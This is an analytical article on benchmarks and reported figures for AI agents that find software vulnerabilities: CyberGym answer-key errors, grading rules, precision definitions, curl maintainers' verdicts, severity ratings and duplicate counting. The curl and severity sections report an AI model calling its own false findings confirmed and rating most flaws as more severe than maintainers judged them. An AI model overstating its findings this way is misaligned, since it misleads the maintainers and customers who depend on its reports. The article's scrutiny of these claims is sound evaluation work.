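1. They took a flaw that OSS-Fuzz had found and that developers had since fixed, along with the input that caused the original crash.
2. They searched the project's history for the exact commit that stopped the crash. This gave them an old version with the flaw and a fixed version without it.
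3. They had GPT-4.1 turn the developers' note on that commit into a short description of the flaw.
4. The agent gets the old source code and the description, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. It can try out inputs on the old version as it works.
5. The input passes if it crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

The description usually gives the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. CyberGym therefore measures whether an agent can reproduce a flaw once it has a description. This is hard, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report. But an agent that searches a customer's code has to notice the flaw without a description. CyberGym has a version without descriptions, which is closer to discovery, but it isn't the main test.

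Scores have risen quickly from the original paper's best result of 22%, by GPT-5. In June 2026 OpenAI reported 85.6% for GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's model. By November GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had reached 85.3%. OpenAI described the test correctly, but the same announcement calls GPT‑5.5‑Cyber its strongest model for finding and helping to patch vulnerabilities, so a reader could easily take the 85.6% as a measure of how well it finds them.

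### Errors in the answer key

Every test depends on someone recording the right answers, and some of those answers are often wrong. Korda and Evron cite a study of widely used vulnerability datasets in which between 20% and 71% of the labels were inaccurate, depending on the dataset. CyberGym's pass rule has two weak points, although it looks safer because it relies on running the program. The old version may contain other flaws that the fixed version happens to lack, and the fixed version may not be completely fixed.

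Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 CyberGym tasks in November 2026. For each task, they used the original crash report to identify the flaw that caused the crash, then checked whether the description, the patch and the two versions of the program all matched that flaw. They labelled 338 tasks (22.4%) as inconsistent.

| Problem | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
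| The fixed version still contains a flaw that fits the description | 205 |
| The description and the patch both concern a different flaw from the one behind the crash | 110 |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 |
| Only the patch is wrong | 9 |

One of the 205 is a task about rawspeed, a library that decodes photographs. The developers had forgotten to check for the end of a row of pixels. Their first fix added the check for red and blue pixels but not for green ones. An input that exploits the same mistake through the green pixels therefore crashes the library both before and after that fix, and is counted as a failure. GLM-5.3 appears to have failed the task this way.

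A language model did most of the labelling, in two separate rounds. The two rounds gave the same label for 1,400 tasks, and human experts settled the other 107. Reviewers who hadn't seen the labels then rechecked 90 of the 1,400 and overturned two labels, both of which had wrongly marked a task as inconsistent.

A faulty task doesn't necessarily produce a wrong score. For instance, the main test doesn't use the patch, so the nine tasks where only the patch is wrong shouldn't affect its scores. To see how much scores might change, Ding and Wu took a complete run by GLM-5.3 and checked whether each input had triggered the intended flaw. They counted a crash as a hit if it was of the same type as the original and happened in the same three functions. Otherwise, a language model compared the causes of the two crashes.

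GLM-5.3 had passed 1,286 tasks. In 89 of them, its input had triggered a flaw other than the intended one, and in another 10 there wasn't enough evidence to tell. Without those 99, its score falls from 85.3% to 78.8%. In a task about HarfBuzz, a library for laying out text, the intended flaw was in the code for one kind of font table, but the agent's input crashed the code for another. The input passed only because the developers had also fixed that second flaw by the time of the "fixed" version. Another 20 inputs triggered the right flaw but were wrongly failed because the fixed version crashed as well.

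Correcting the faulty tasks wouldn't fully solve this, because 39 of the 89 wrong passes came from tasks in which the audit had found no problem.

Ding and Wu acknowledge that the audit has limits. Nobody has independently checked the verdicts on which flaw each input triggered. Both rounds of labelling used the same model and instructions, so they could share the same mistakes. The results also come from one run of one model, so nobody can simply subtract 6.6 points from OpenAI's score. Still, the results are a good reason not to read much into small differences between scores. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber leads Claude Mythos 5 by about 27 tasks, far fewer than the 99 that GLM-5.3 lost under stricter grading.

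### Checking against a third version

Lee and colleagues grade inputs more carefully in SEC-bench Pro. They run each input on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions of the program, the last of which includes all later fixes. A language model then reads the three sets of results and decides whether the crash matches the intended flaw. The latest version helps when the first fix was incomplete. For example, one input triggered the right flaw in the Linux kernel but also crashed the fixed version, because a closely related flaw remained. The latest version handled the input safely, which helped confirm that the input was valid.

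Lee and colleagues compared this method with two simpler rules. Their results for the 103 V8 flaws show how much depends on the choice:

| Model | Any crash in the old version | Crash in the old version, clean exit from the fixed one | Three versions and a language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 18 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42 | 16 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 | 17 | 23 |

The three models look about equally good under the clean-exit rule, but GPT-5.5 solves more than twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 under the three-version method. Lee and colleagues checked the grading by hand and found that the clean-exit rule had rejected 204 of the 464 correct solutions across all their runs. The language model had rejected 13 of them and accepted four incorrect solutions. Lee and colleagues made the final decisions themselves, so this isn't an independent check, but they inspected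 every accepted input and every rejected one that had crashed the old version.

They also found that the results depended on the level of access. In an earlier round of grading, they had run every Linux input with full administrator rights. GPT-5.5 had 73 successes on flaws that an ordinary user should be able to exploit, and 49 of them failed when rerun without those rights.

OpenAI describes SEC-bench Pro as a test of vulnerability discovery. That description fits it better than it would fit CyberGym, because the agent gets no description of the flaw. But the agent is given the source files to look at, the type of flaw to look for and the kind of error to expect. A customer couldn't provide any of this information about an unknown flaw. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber scored 69.8% on the benchmark in June, and noze reports a score of 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

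### Giving credit for unknown flaws

Better grading doesn't help an agent that finds a real flaw missing from the benchmark's list. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *MobileCyBench* by not using a list of flaws to score agents. They wrote down things an attacker should never be able to do to each of 13 Android apps. They then wrote 495 probes, small programs that check whether any of those things has happened.

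Home Assistant, for example, is an app that can unlock the front door when its owner's phone arrives home. No other app on the phone should be able to change the location it reports, so one probe compares the location stored on the server before and after an attack. An agent found that any app on the phone could send Home Assistant a false location. Nobody had previously reported this flaw, which now has a CVE, but the probe still detected the change in location.

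Building and running the test uncovered 23 previously unreported flaws, 12 of which the apps' maintainers have confirmed so far. Some of the 495 probes were general checks, such as whether the app had crashed, and none of these was ever triggered. Each of the 124 successful attacks triggered a probe written for the app it targeted, so a test that checked only for crashes would have missed them all.

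The method takes about 30 hours of work per app, and the probes cover only the rules that the researchers thought of, so an app may be insecure even if no probe goes off. Recall can't be calculated either, because nobody knows how many flaws the apps contain. The best agent, running on GPT-5.6-Sol, set off a probe in seven of the 13 apps when it attacked from another app on the same phone without seeing the source code. That is a success rate per app, which an agent could achieve by finding a single flaw in each of the seven.

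### What developers could disclose about private tests

OpenAI has a good reason to keep its golden repositories private, since publishing the answers would make the repositories useless for testing future models. Contamination is still possible if the known flaws came from public projects, because a model could have read about them in training.

A developer can describe a test in some detail without naming a project or a flaw. Besides the basic numbers missing from the Aardvark announcement, OpenAI could publish:

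- how it chose the projects, and which programming languages they use
- recall for each broad type of flaw
- how many of the known flaws became public before the model's training ended
- how it planted the seeded flaws, and whether anyone else checked that they were exploitable
- whether the agent had internet access
- how many errors reviewers have found in the answer key

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* tests models on 100 private web applications and publishes the number of applications, the rule for passing and every model's score. The best model had solved 22 as of late November 2026. The site also advertises similar applications as training data for AI, so readers have to trust that it keeps the two sets separate.

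Developers could go further by publishing a hash commitment to the answer key before a test, as Anthropic does for its findings. If they released the key when they retired the test, outsiders could confirm that nobody had changed it after seeing the results, and could look for the kinds of errors that Ding and Wu found in CyberGym. It's too late to commit in advance to the key for the original golden repositories, but OpenAI could still release any of those repositories it no longer uses.

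## False positives and overstated severity

Recall ignores false alarms, but somebody has to read every report an agent sends. Precision takes the wrong ones into account. If TP is the number of correct reports and FP the number of false positives, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

An agent that sends 200 reports, of which 150 are correct, has a precision of 75%.

### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

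Developers more often quote a false positive rate, and the term can mean two quite different things. Security teams usually mean the share of reports that are wrong. In this example that is 25%, or 1 minus the precision. Statisticians mean the share of sound items that a test flags by mistake:

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Here TN, the number of true negatives, counts the sound items that the test correctly leaves alone.

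The two rates can differ widely because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 100 of them contain a flaw. An agent flags 80 of the flawed functions and 1% of the sound ones, or 99 more. By the statisticians' definition, its false positive rate is 1%, but 99 of its 179 reports are wrong, or 55%. If the developers then fix all but 10 of the flaws, an agent with the same detection and false positive rates would flag 8 flawed functions and about 100 sound ones, and 93% of its reports would be wrong. Precision therefore depends on the code as well as the agent, and it tends to be lowest for software that people have already checked thoroughly.

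Published false positive rates for vulnerability-hunting agents mostly seem to be the share of an agent's reports that are wrong, though developers rarely say so. For example, *Not a security issue* (2026) cites a false positive rate of 89% that the software maintainer ISC reported for one platform. That is almost certainly a share of reports, since nobody would use a tool that flagged 89% of all sound code.

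### OpenAI's noise reductions

OpenAI reported after the Codex Security beta that false positive rates had fallen by more than 50%. That could mean a drop from 80% to just under 40%, or from 10% to just under 5%. Users would still throw away nearly two in every five reports in the first case, but fewer than one in twenty in the second. OpenAI also said it had cut the rate of findings with over-reported severity by more than 90%, which could be a drop from 50% to just under 5%, or from 10% to just under 1%.

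The largest noise reduction OpenAI reports is 84%, which it achieved "in one case". It doesn't define noise, which could include trivial bugs as well as false positives. If noise means the number of unwanted reports, an agent can reduce it by reporting less of everything. An agent that went from 900 unwanted reports and 100 useful ones to 144 unwanted and 50 useful would cut noise by 84% and raise precision from 10% to 26%, but it would also report half as many real vulnerabilities. OpenAI says that precision increased when it scanned the same repositories over time, but it gives no recall figures for those scans, so readers can't tell whether the agent also started to miss more vulnerabilities.

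Some of the improvement may also have come from user feedback. When someone changes the criticality of a finding, Codex Security can use the change to correct its threat model and make later scans more precise. A repository that had been in the beta for months could have benefited from a lot of this feedback, so a new customer's repository, which has none, might start with much more noise.

OpenAI presents its claim that critical findings appeared in under 0.1% of commits as evidence that the agent keeps noise low. The figure does limit the false positive rate in the statistical sense. Even if all 792 critical findings were wrong, the agent raised a false critical alarm on at most 0.07% of the 1.2 million commits. At that rate, a team that makes 1,000 commits a month would get less than one critical report a month, plus about nine rated high, going by the 10,561 high-severity findings. These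 are too few to overwhelm the team, but their precision, the share that are correct, is still unknown.

The 19.5% of findings that passed validation in OpenAI's security sprint isn't a measure of precision either, because a flaw that nobody could reproduce may still be real.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme's first weeks, also compares false positive rates without stating them. It reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with Claude Mythos Preview, and that Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers.

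### Anthropic's 94.2%

Anthropic reports that 6,009 of the 6,376 open-source findings that outside firms had reviewed were true positives, a rate of 94.2%. According to Anthropic, the firms reproduce each issue, judge whether it is a real bug and how severe it is, and write the report for the maintainers. The rate and the counts together are much better evidence than a percentage reduction reported without the starting rate.

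The definition of a true positive is generous. It includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the bugs fall outside the project's threat model or sit in code that an attacker can't normally reach. Anthropic says it has to rely on the firms' judgment because it learns what the maintainers think only after they have read the report, and it warns that a firm may mark a finding as true or false in error. It calls the number of true positives only "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches take longer to appear.

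The confirmation rate may also depend on which findings the firms saw. As of May 2026, they had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates and confirmed 90.8% of those. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reported an objection from Echo, a company that sells software supply chain security, that the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample, so the percentage might describe only the best candidates.

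Anthropic's numbers support Echo on the first point. Claude had rated 27% of the May candidates as high or critical, but reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings with those ratings, equal to about 92% of the firms' total of 1,900. Anthropic says it gives priority to severe findings. It is less clear whether this raised the true positive rate. Subtracting the severe findings leaves roughly 148 that Claude had rated medium or low, and the firms confirmed about 139 of these, or 94%. The subtraction is rough because Anthropic reviewed a few of the severe findings itself. Nobody has said how Anthropic picked the less severe ones, but these numbers give no sign that lower-rated candidates were more likely to be false positives.

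The true positive rate has also gone up since May. If the November totals still include all the earlier reviews, the firms have since confirmed 4,283 of another 4,476 findings, or 96%. Better models or better selection of which findings to send could explain the increase.

By November, the firms hadn't reviewed 31,590 of the 37,966 candidates. If q is the share of those that are real, then

overall precision = (6,009 + 31,590q) / 37,966

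| Share of unreviewed candidates that are real | Overall precision |
| --- | --- |
| 94.2%, the same as the reviewed ones | 94% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 0% | 16% |

The last row is a lower bound, not a realistic estimate. A low overall figure wouldn't be scandalous, because Anthropic counts candidates before any triage. But the published counts are consistent with every row. Anthropic could narrow the range with little extra work by asking the firms to review 400 randomly chosen candidates, about 6% of the number they have already reviewed. This would estimate the overall precision to within about five percentage points.

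In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) raised a different doubt, about an earlier version of the rate, 91.4%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Anthropic's public ledger at the time listed 247 findings as withdrawn or duplicate and only 202 as fixed. I think this is weak evidence against the rate. Fixes take a long time, and Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to its details produces a new one. Even if all 247 had been false positives, they would have made up 9% of the 2,736 entries, close to the 8.6% implied by a true positive rate of 91.4%.

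The bigger limitation for maintainers is that the 94.2% excludes the reports Anthropic sent them directly, which make up 63% of the total.

### What curl's maintainers counted as real

Any precision figure depends heavily on what counts as a real vulnerability, as the results for curl show. curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about two scans of it with Anthropic's models.

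daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describes a scan of about 178,000 lines of curl's code in May 2026. Someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview ran the scan and sent the maintainers a report with five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", which the model itself had confirmed. After several hours of work, the maintainers agreed with one of the five and rated it low severity. Another was an ordinary bug. They called the other three false positives because curl's documentation already describes those shortcomings. The report also listed about twenty bugs that the model didn't consider vulnerabilities, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, found barely any false positives among those.

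daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a larger batch. On 5 November 2026, three days after the date of Anthropic's dashboard figures, the company's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five. They judged 36 to be just bugs and three not to be bugs at all, and rejected one as completely wrong. That report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

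| Maintainers' verdict | May 2026 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| No real problem | 3 | 4 |
| Total claimed as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

By curl's standard, the November reports had a precision of 11%. But 41 of the 45 identified a real problem in the code, so by a looser standard the precision was 91%, close to Anthropic's 94.2%. Both Anthropic's figure and curl's could be accurate. Many of the 36 reports that curl classed as bugs but not vulnerabilities might count as true positives under Anthropic's rule, depending on how an outside firm judged them. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often described problems as vulnerabilities.

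Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and now treats more of the unlikely or far-fetched cases as bugs. The share of "just a bug" verdicts had averaged about 43% earlier in 2026, compared with 80% for this batch. Some of the 36 would probably have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. OSS Scanner's own severity ratings were also fairly modest, with 44 of the 45 rated low and one medium.

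Maintainers worn down by constant reports may have a reason to call a vulnerability an ordinary bug. Stenberg has written about this strain and says he wants to reject more reports of problems that don't hurt any users. But since late October 2026 curl has handled less serious reports in public on GitHub, so anyone can read the 45 reports and dispute the maintainers' verdicts, which nobody can do with OpenAI's percentages.

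The 11% figure is also a poor guide to results on other software. Before the May scan, AI tools including Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over about ten months, and the code had also been through years of fuzzing and paid audits. As in the example of the 10,000 functions, precision tends to fall as the real flaws run out. If the same agent scanned a project that nobody had scanned before, a much higher share of its findings might be real vulnerabilities.

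Low precision can be acceptable if the agent occasionally finds something serious. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a flaw in how curl uploads data that could let a malicious server run code on the user's machine. The curl project rated the flaw high severity, only the third to get that rating since 2021, and brought its next release forward by two weeks. The 45 reports in November contained nothing as serious, and eleven of the bugs they described were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. He thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part in the programme if the findings stayed this trivial.

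### Where a project draws the line

Some projects write down what they don't regard as a vulnerability. curl's policy lists sixteen categories, which *Not a security issue* describes in detail. One covers crashes that a malicious server can cause by making curl follow a null pointer. Another covers attacks that require tricking a user into running a particular curl command. The policy gives a reason for each exclusion. For the second, the reason is that an attacker who can persuade someone to run a command could also have them delete all their files, so the weakness in curl makes little difference.

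An agent that reads such a policy can do some of the triage itself. One scanner found that part of curl's code calls itself with no depth limit, and it crashed curl with a 150,000-line settings file it had written. It then filed the problem as an ordinary bug, because an attacker would have to control the user's settings or command line. An agent that hadn't read the policy could have reported the same crash as a vulnerability, with a working demonstration attached. Its precision would have been lower by curl's standard, even though it had found the same flaw.

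This also limits what a demonstration can prove. In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent looks for possible attacks on a program and another carries them out. A separate checker, which neither agent controls, decides whether an attack has worked. That guards against an agent declaring its own findings confirmed, as Mythos did with curl. But such a checker can only establish that an attack has a particular effect, and the project still has to decide whether that effect counts as a security problem.

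Even people who know the software well can disagree about whether a bug is a vulnerability. One reporter found that curl would accept the wrong security certificate for a web address that begins with a dot. The maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025 but wouldn't call it a vulnerability. Such addresses are invalid in the internet's naming system, so an attack would require several very unlikely conditions. According to daniel.haxx.se, the reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that handles disputes over CVEs, and it sided with curl after more than four months. A precision figure that counted this report as a false positive would be correct by curl's rules, even though the report identified a real bug in the certificate check.

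### Severity ratings

A report can correctly identify a flaw and still exaggerate how serious it is. This matters because teams usually deal with the most severe reports first, and AI developers like to quote the most severe findings. By May 2026 Anthropic was reporting 6,202 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, a count that relied on the model's own estimates.

Early evidence for the model's severity estimates looked good. Anthropic reported that its contractors agreed with the model on severity in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cited this figure but objected that the public still didn't know how often the model flagged sound code.

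The results were worse in the larger sample that Anthropic published in May. Of the 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, reviewers judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be valid but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, or 69% of the valid findings. The drop from 89% is striking because agreeing that a flaw belongs in the top two levels should be easier than agreeing on its exact rating, though the two samples contained different flaws.

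Anthropic accounted for this by applying the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings, and estimated that nearly 3,900 would turn out to be high or critical. The correction is fair if the 4,450 unreviewed findings are like the reviewed ones. Echo's objection applies here too.

Maintainers have been stricter than the reviewers. Garrity compared severity ratings for the findings in Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% at those levels. Maintainers therefore kept between 47% and 56% of Claude's high and critical findings at those two levels, depending on how many of Claude's lower ratings they raised. Garrity suspects that the model was making a generic judgement without expert instructions on how to rate severity. The ledger doesn't include the reasoning behind each rating, so outsiders can't easily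 check this.

Echo compared the ratings for 27 flaws that had CVEs in May, using independent scores and those of the maintainers:

| Severity | Claude Mythos Preview | Maintainers and independent scorers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 of the 27 flaws. The model had rated 13 of them too high and one, in a tool called jq, too low. Only one of its eight critical ratings held up. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that share is wide, from 2% to 47%, but all of it is below half. The 27 flaws may not be typical, because they were among the first findings to get that far. Echo and VulnCheck both sell security products, so they have some interest in showing that a model's ratings need checking. But reviewers paid by Anthropic also lowered many ratings.

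### Facts that aren't in the code

Echo's clearest example is a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs automated workflows for different teams or customers and keeps their work in separate areas called namespaces. Mythos found a way for an attacker to control workflows in someone else's namespace and rated the flaw critical. Temporal's maintainers rated it 2.3 out of 10, which is low. Help Net Security explained that the attacker would already need a namespace with a privileged internal credential, and could affect only workflows they already knew about. Mythos was right that the flaw posed a real danger, but it misjudged how likely an attacker was to be in a position to use it.

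Mythos rated a flaw in MinIO, a program for storing files, as critical. An outside firm rated it high, and MinIO settled on medium. An attacker would need a token with full control of the storage cluster, and even then could only read data. GCVE's *GHSA-xh8f-g2qw-gcm7* (2026), a public record of the flaw, also lists its severity as moderate.

Severity scores on the 0-to-10 scale usually come from CVSS, a standard scoring system. In version 3.1, the assessor answers eight basic questions, including whether an attacker can reach the software over a network, what privileges they need, whether a user has to do something first, and how much the attack harms the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. A model can answer some of these from the source code, for instance by finding that a function doesn't check a password. But the code may not show whether the function runs on a public website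 or on one machine in a locked room, or who holds the credentials it requires.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a guide to the company's commercial scanner, acknowledges that the threat model Claude writes from the code can miss how the software is deployed and which risks the customer has accepted. Customers can supply this information, and Claude then uses the corrected threat model to rate its findings.

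The guide's examples show how much such facts can change a rating. A flaw that requires a login and lets an attacker send commands to a database is rated high if the attacker can read and change data, but only medium if they can see just a few harmless fields. The faulty line of code could be identical in both cases. The critical rating is only for flaws that anyone can exploit over the network to read and change data, without a login, a victim's help or any special conditions. The Temporal and MinIO flaws therefore couldn't have been critical, because both attacks require a credential that most people don't have.

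Human assessors also disagree about these questions. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Apache Software Foundation as of 12/31/2025* compares scores from the US government's vulnerability database with those of Apache, which develops the affected software. For one flaw, CVE-2024-24773, the two matched on seven of the eight questions but disagreed about whether an attacker needed high or low privileges. A model that disagreed with one of them might have agreed with the other. But random disagreement would push ratings up about as often as down, and 13 of Echo's 14 mismatches went in the same direction.

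Maintainers also don't always know how people use their software. According to daniel.haxx.se, curl's team can't take its users' circumstances into account, so it rates each flaw from the point of view of curl alone and accepts that an affected user might rate it differently. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity. That is a sensible rule for handling reports, but a business that uses the software in an unusual way may still have good reason to treat a "low" flaw as urgent.

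OpenAI's agent may have rated its 792 critical findings more accurately than Claude rated its findings in open-source projects, because OpenAI's customers could correct the agent's threat model. OpenAI could show whether this is true by publishing how many of the 792 findings its customers kept rated as critical.

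## Duplicate findings

A report can describe a real flaw and rate it correctly but still duplicate what the maintainers already know. Simon Kelley maintains dnsmasq, a small program that handles network addresses on many home routers. *dnsmasq vulnerabilities, including attacker DNS redirect, privilege escalation, and heap manipulation* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays the announcement Kelley wrote in May when he released fixes for six serious flaws. He had spent much of the previous two months sorting through bug reports and "weeding duplicates (so many duplicates!)".

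Duplicates can arise in four ways:

- An agent reports the same flaw twice, for instance after scanning the same code on different days.
- An agent produces several crashes that look different but come from one mistake in the code.
- The maintainers already know about the flaw, or have already fixed it.
- Someone else finds the flaw independently and reports it at about the same time, which researchers call a collision.

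Repeats and crashes with a shared cause inflate a developer's own total, because one flaw counts several times. A report of a known issue describes a real flaw but doesn't make the software safer. In a collision, both finders have done useful work, and the flaw is counted twice only if someone adds their totals together.

### Deciding whether two reports match

Testers often identify duplicate crashes by comparing their signatures. After a crash, the sanitizer prints the chain of functions that were running, starting with the one that failed. The tester keeps the type of error and the first few functions as the signature, and treats crashes with the same signature as duplicates. Ding and Wu used a similar rule in their audit of CyberGym. Testers can also compare locations in the source code, which works for flaws that don't crash the program. The most reliable method is usually to fix the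 flaw behind one report and rerun the input from the other. If that input no longer crashes the program, the two reports probably had the same cause.

Suppose an agent produces six inputs that crash an image viewer:

| Input | Function that crashed | Called by | Mistake behind the crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | copy_row | read_png | Nobody checks the image's width |
| 2 | copy_row | read_gif | Nobody checks the image's width |
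| 3 | copy_row | read_gif | Nobody checks the image's width |
| 4 | scale | read_png | Nobody checks the image's width |
| 5 | free_image | close_palette | The program releases a palette twice |
| 6 | free_image | close_animation | The program releases a frame twice |

The number of flaws depends on the rule:

| Rule | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Count every input | 6 |
| Merge crashes with the same function and caller | 5 |
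| Merge crashes in the same function | 3 |
| Merge crashes that one fix removes | 3 |

The last two totals match only by coincidence. Comparing functions counts the unchecked width as two flaws, because it crashes the program in two places, and counts two separate mistakes as one, because both show up in free_image. An engineer who fixed one crash from each group would leave a flaw in the program.

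Counting fixes is also an imperfect way to count flaws, because developers can fix the same problem in different ways. The viewer's developers could check the width once, where the program reads the start of the file, or separately in the code for PNG and GIF files. With separate checks, the same six inputs would count as four flaws. In dnsmasq, Kelley patched the stable version, but for some of the flaws he rewrote the development version more thoroughly to remove the root cause. Counting fixes could therefore give different totals for the two versions.

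Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QRYCJNAP · dnsmasq* (2026) describes another dnsmasq flaw, in a loop that reads a list in a DNS response. The loop moves forward by too few bytes, so an empty item can keep it in the same place forever, and dnsmasq stops responding. A second loop, about 170 lines later, has the same mistake. Anthropic counts the two loops as one finding, but a tester who compared line numbers would count two.

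Signatures can also leave out the information that identifies a flaw. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-PCBAKVPB · dnsmasq* (2026) covers a different flaw, which Claude confirmed by running the faulty loop in a small test program. The first two functions in the crash trace belong to the sanitizer and the third to the test program, so a three-function signature would contain nothing specific to dnsmasq. Any other flaw that misused the same text-formatting function in a similar test could have the same signature. Anthropic titled one finding in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, after a line in the sanitizer's own code.

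Counting separate vulnerabilities as one finding makes the total too low. For example, one Anthropic finding in the FreeBSD operating system has two CVEs, and its title names two problems in different functions.

Readers need to know what a developer means by "unique". Anthropic reported of its work on Firefox that Claude had found "fifty more unique crashing inputs" while researchers were still checking the first flaw. Those inputs could come from fifty flaws or from far fewer. When searching for unknown flaws in open-source software, Anthropic had Claude remove duplicate crashes before people checked the rest. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes duplicate checks by an automated pipeline and by Trail of Bits engineers, who review every security issue before it reaches a maintainer. OpenAI doesn't state how many duplicates these checks remove.

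### Anthropic's November correction

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic lowered three totals on its dashboard: all findings reported to maintainers, findings maintainers had acknowledged, and findings it had reported directly, without a check by an outside firm. It stopped counting many findings that it had marked as duplicates of its other findings, and some that it had withdrawn. Some maintainers had therefore received more than one report of the same flaw from Anthropic, and had apparently replied to some of the repeats.

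Anthropic's note doesn't give the size of the reduction. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck counted two ledger entries marked as duplicates in September. For November, the text gives 1,654 and the table gives 1,670, with no explanation for the difference. Either number is about 23% of the 7,349 entries in the ledger. VulnCheck reports 4.4% because it divides by all 37,966 candidates, most of which aren't in the ledger.

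If Anthropic had still counted 1,670 duplicates as reported, its total would have been 6,757 instead of 5,087, about a third higher. This is the most the duplicates could have added, since Anthropic may not have sent all of them to maintainers.

VulnCheck reads the increase as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's findings wait in a queue. But if Anthropic followed its own definitions, the 1,600 or so duplicates are repeats of its own findings. It marks a ledger entry as a duplicate if it later found that the entry was "the same bug as another of our findings", and as withdrawn if the issue was already known.

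Withdrawn entries rose only from 245 to 419. This group should include flaws that others had found first, but it also contains findings Anthropic retracted and entries it replaced after editing the details. The term "duplicate" is easy to misread because Anthropic also uses it as a verdict on the pages for individual findings, where it does mean that the issue was already known or that someone had reported it separately.

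Outsiders can't fully check how Anthropic applied these definitions. When the company marks an entry as a duplicate before revealing the finding, the ledger shows only a digest and a date. Nobody can tell from two digests whether the underlying documents describe the same flaw.

VulnCheck also found it odd that the true positive rate had risen while duplicates multiplied, but that rate includes duplicates.

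The total for findings reported through the outside firms didn't fall, which suggests that most of the repeats were in the direct reports, although new reports could have offset a smaller reduction. The number of candidates didn't fall either. Candidates include every distinct crash, and in the image viewer, six distinct crashes had only three causes. The 37,966 candidates would therefore probably come from fewer than 37,966 flaws even if all of them were real.

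Readers can see Anthropic's correction because the company keeps the duplicate entries in its ledger. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about the 792 critical findings from its beta. Software projects often contain copies of the same open-source libraries, so if fifty customers had copied one flawed library, an agent could report the same flaw fifty times. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how it would count those reports.

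### Flaws with more than one finder

Garrity counted 18 findings in Anthropic's September ledger that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If the dates are right, Anthropic's reports didn't cause those patches. Anthropic can claim at most that Claude recognised 18 real flaws, which is less impressive if the fixes were already public when Claude scanned the code. Anthropic counts a finding as patched only if the patch came after its report, so under its own rule these 18 shouldn't be among the 629.

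The dates may be wrong, though. Garrity (2026) noticed the pattern in June and suggested in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the maintainers might have found the flaws themselves or heard about them from another researcher. Anthropic may also have contacted maintainers before the dates it recorded, which could explain the early patches. Its record of the dnsmasq loop shows the maintainer acknowledging the flaw on 21 April, 16 days before Anthropic sent the report, so the maintainer was either replying to somebody else or had already heard from Anthropic.

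The best-documented duplicate finding is in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* (Fort, 2026) describes a flaw that could crash a program when it decrypts data on certain processors. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, reported the flaw on 6 January 2026 and wrote the fix. Anthropic reported the same flaw 63 days later, on 10 March. According to Fort, OpenSSL's advisory names AISLE as the original reporter and Anthropic as a co-reporter.

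AISLE can fairly claim to have reported the flaw first, and Anthropic can claim to have found it too, probably without help, because OpenSSL didn't publish it until 7 April. The two dates show only when each company sent its report, so they don't establish Fort's claim that AISLE's system "found it two months earlier". Anthropic has a long queue of findings, so its model may have found the flaw well before March. Fort's claim fits his view that expertise and engineering matter more than having the strongest model, though he also warns against drawing sweeping conclusions from one case.

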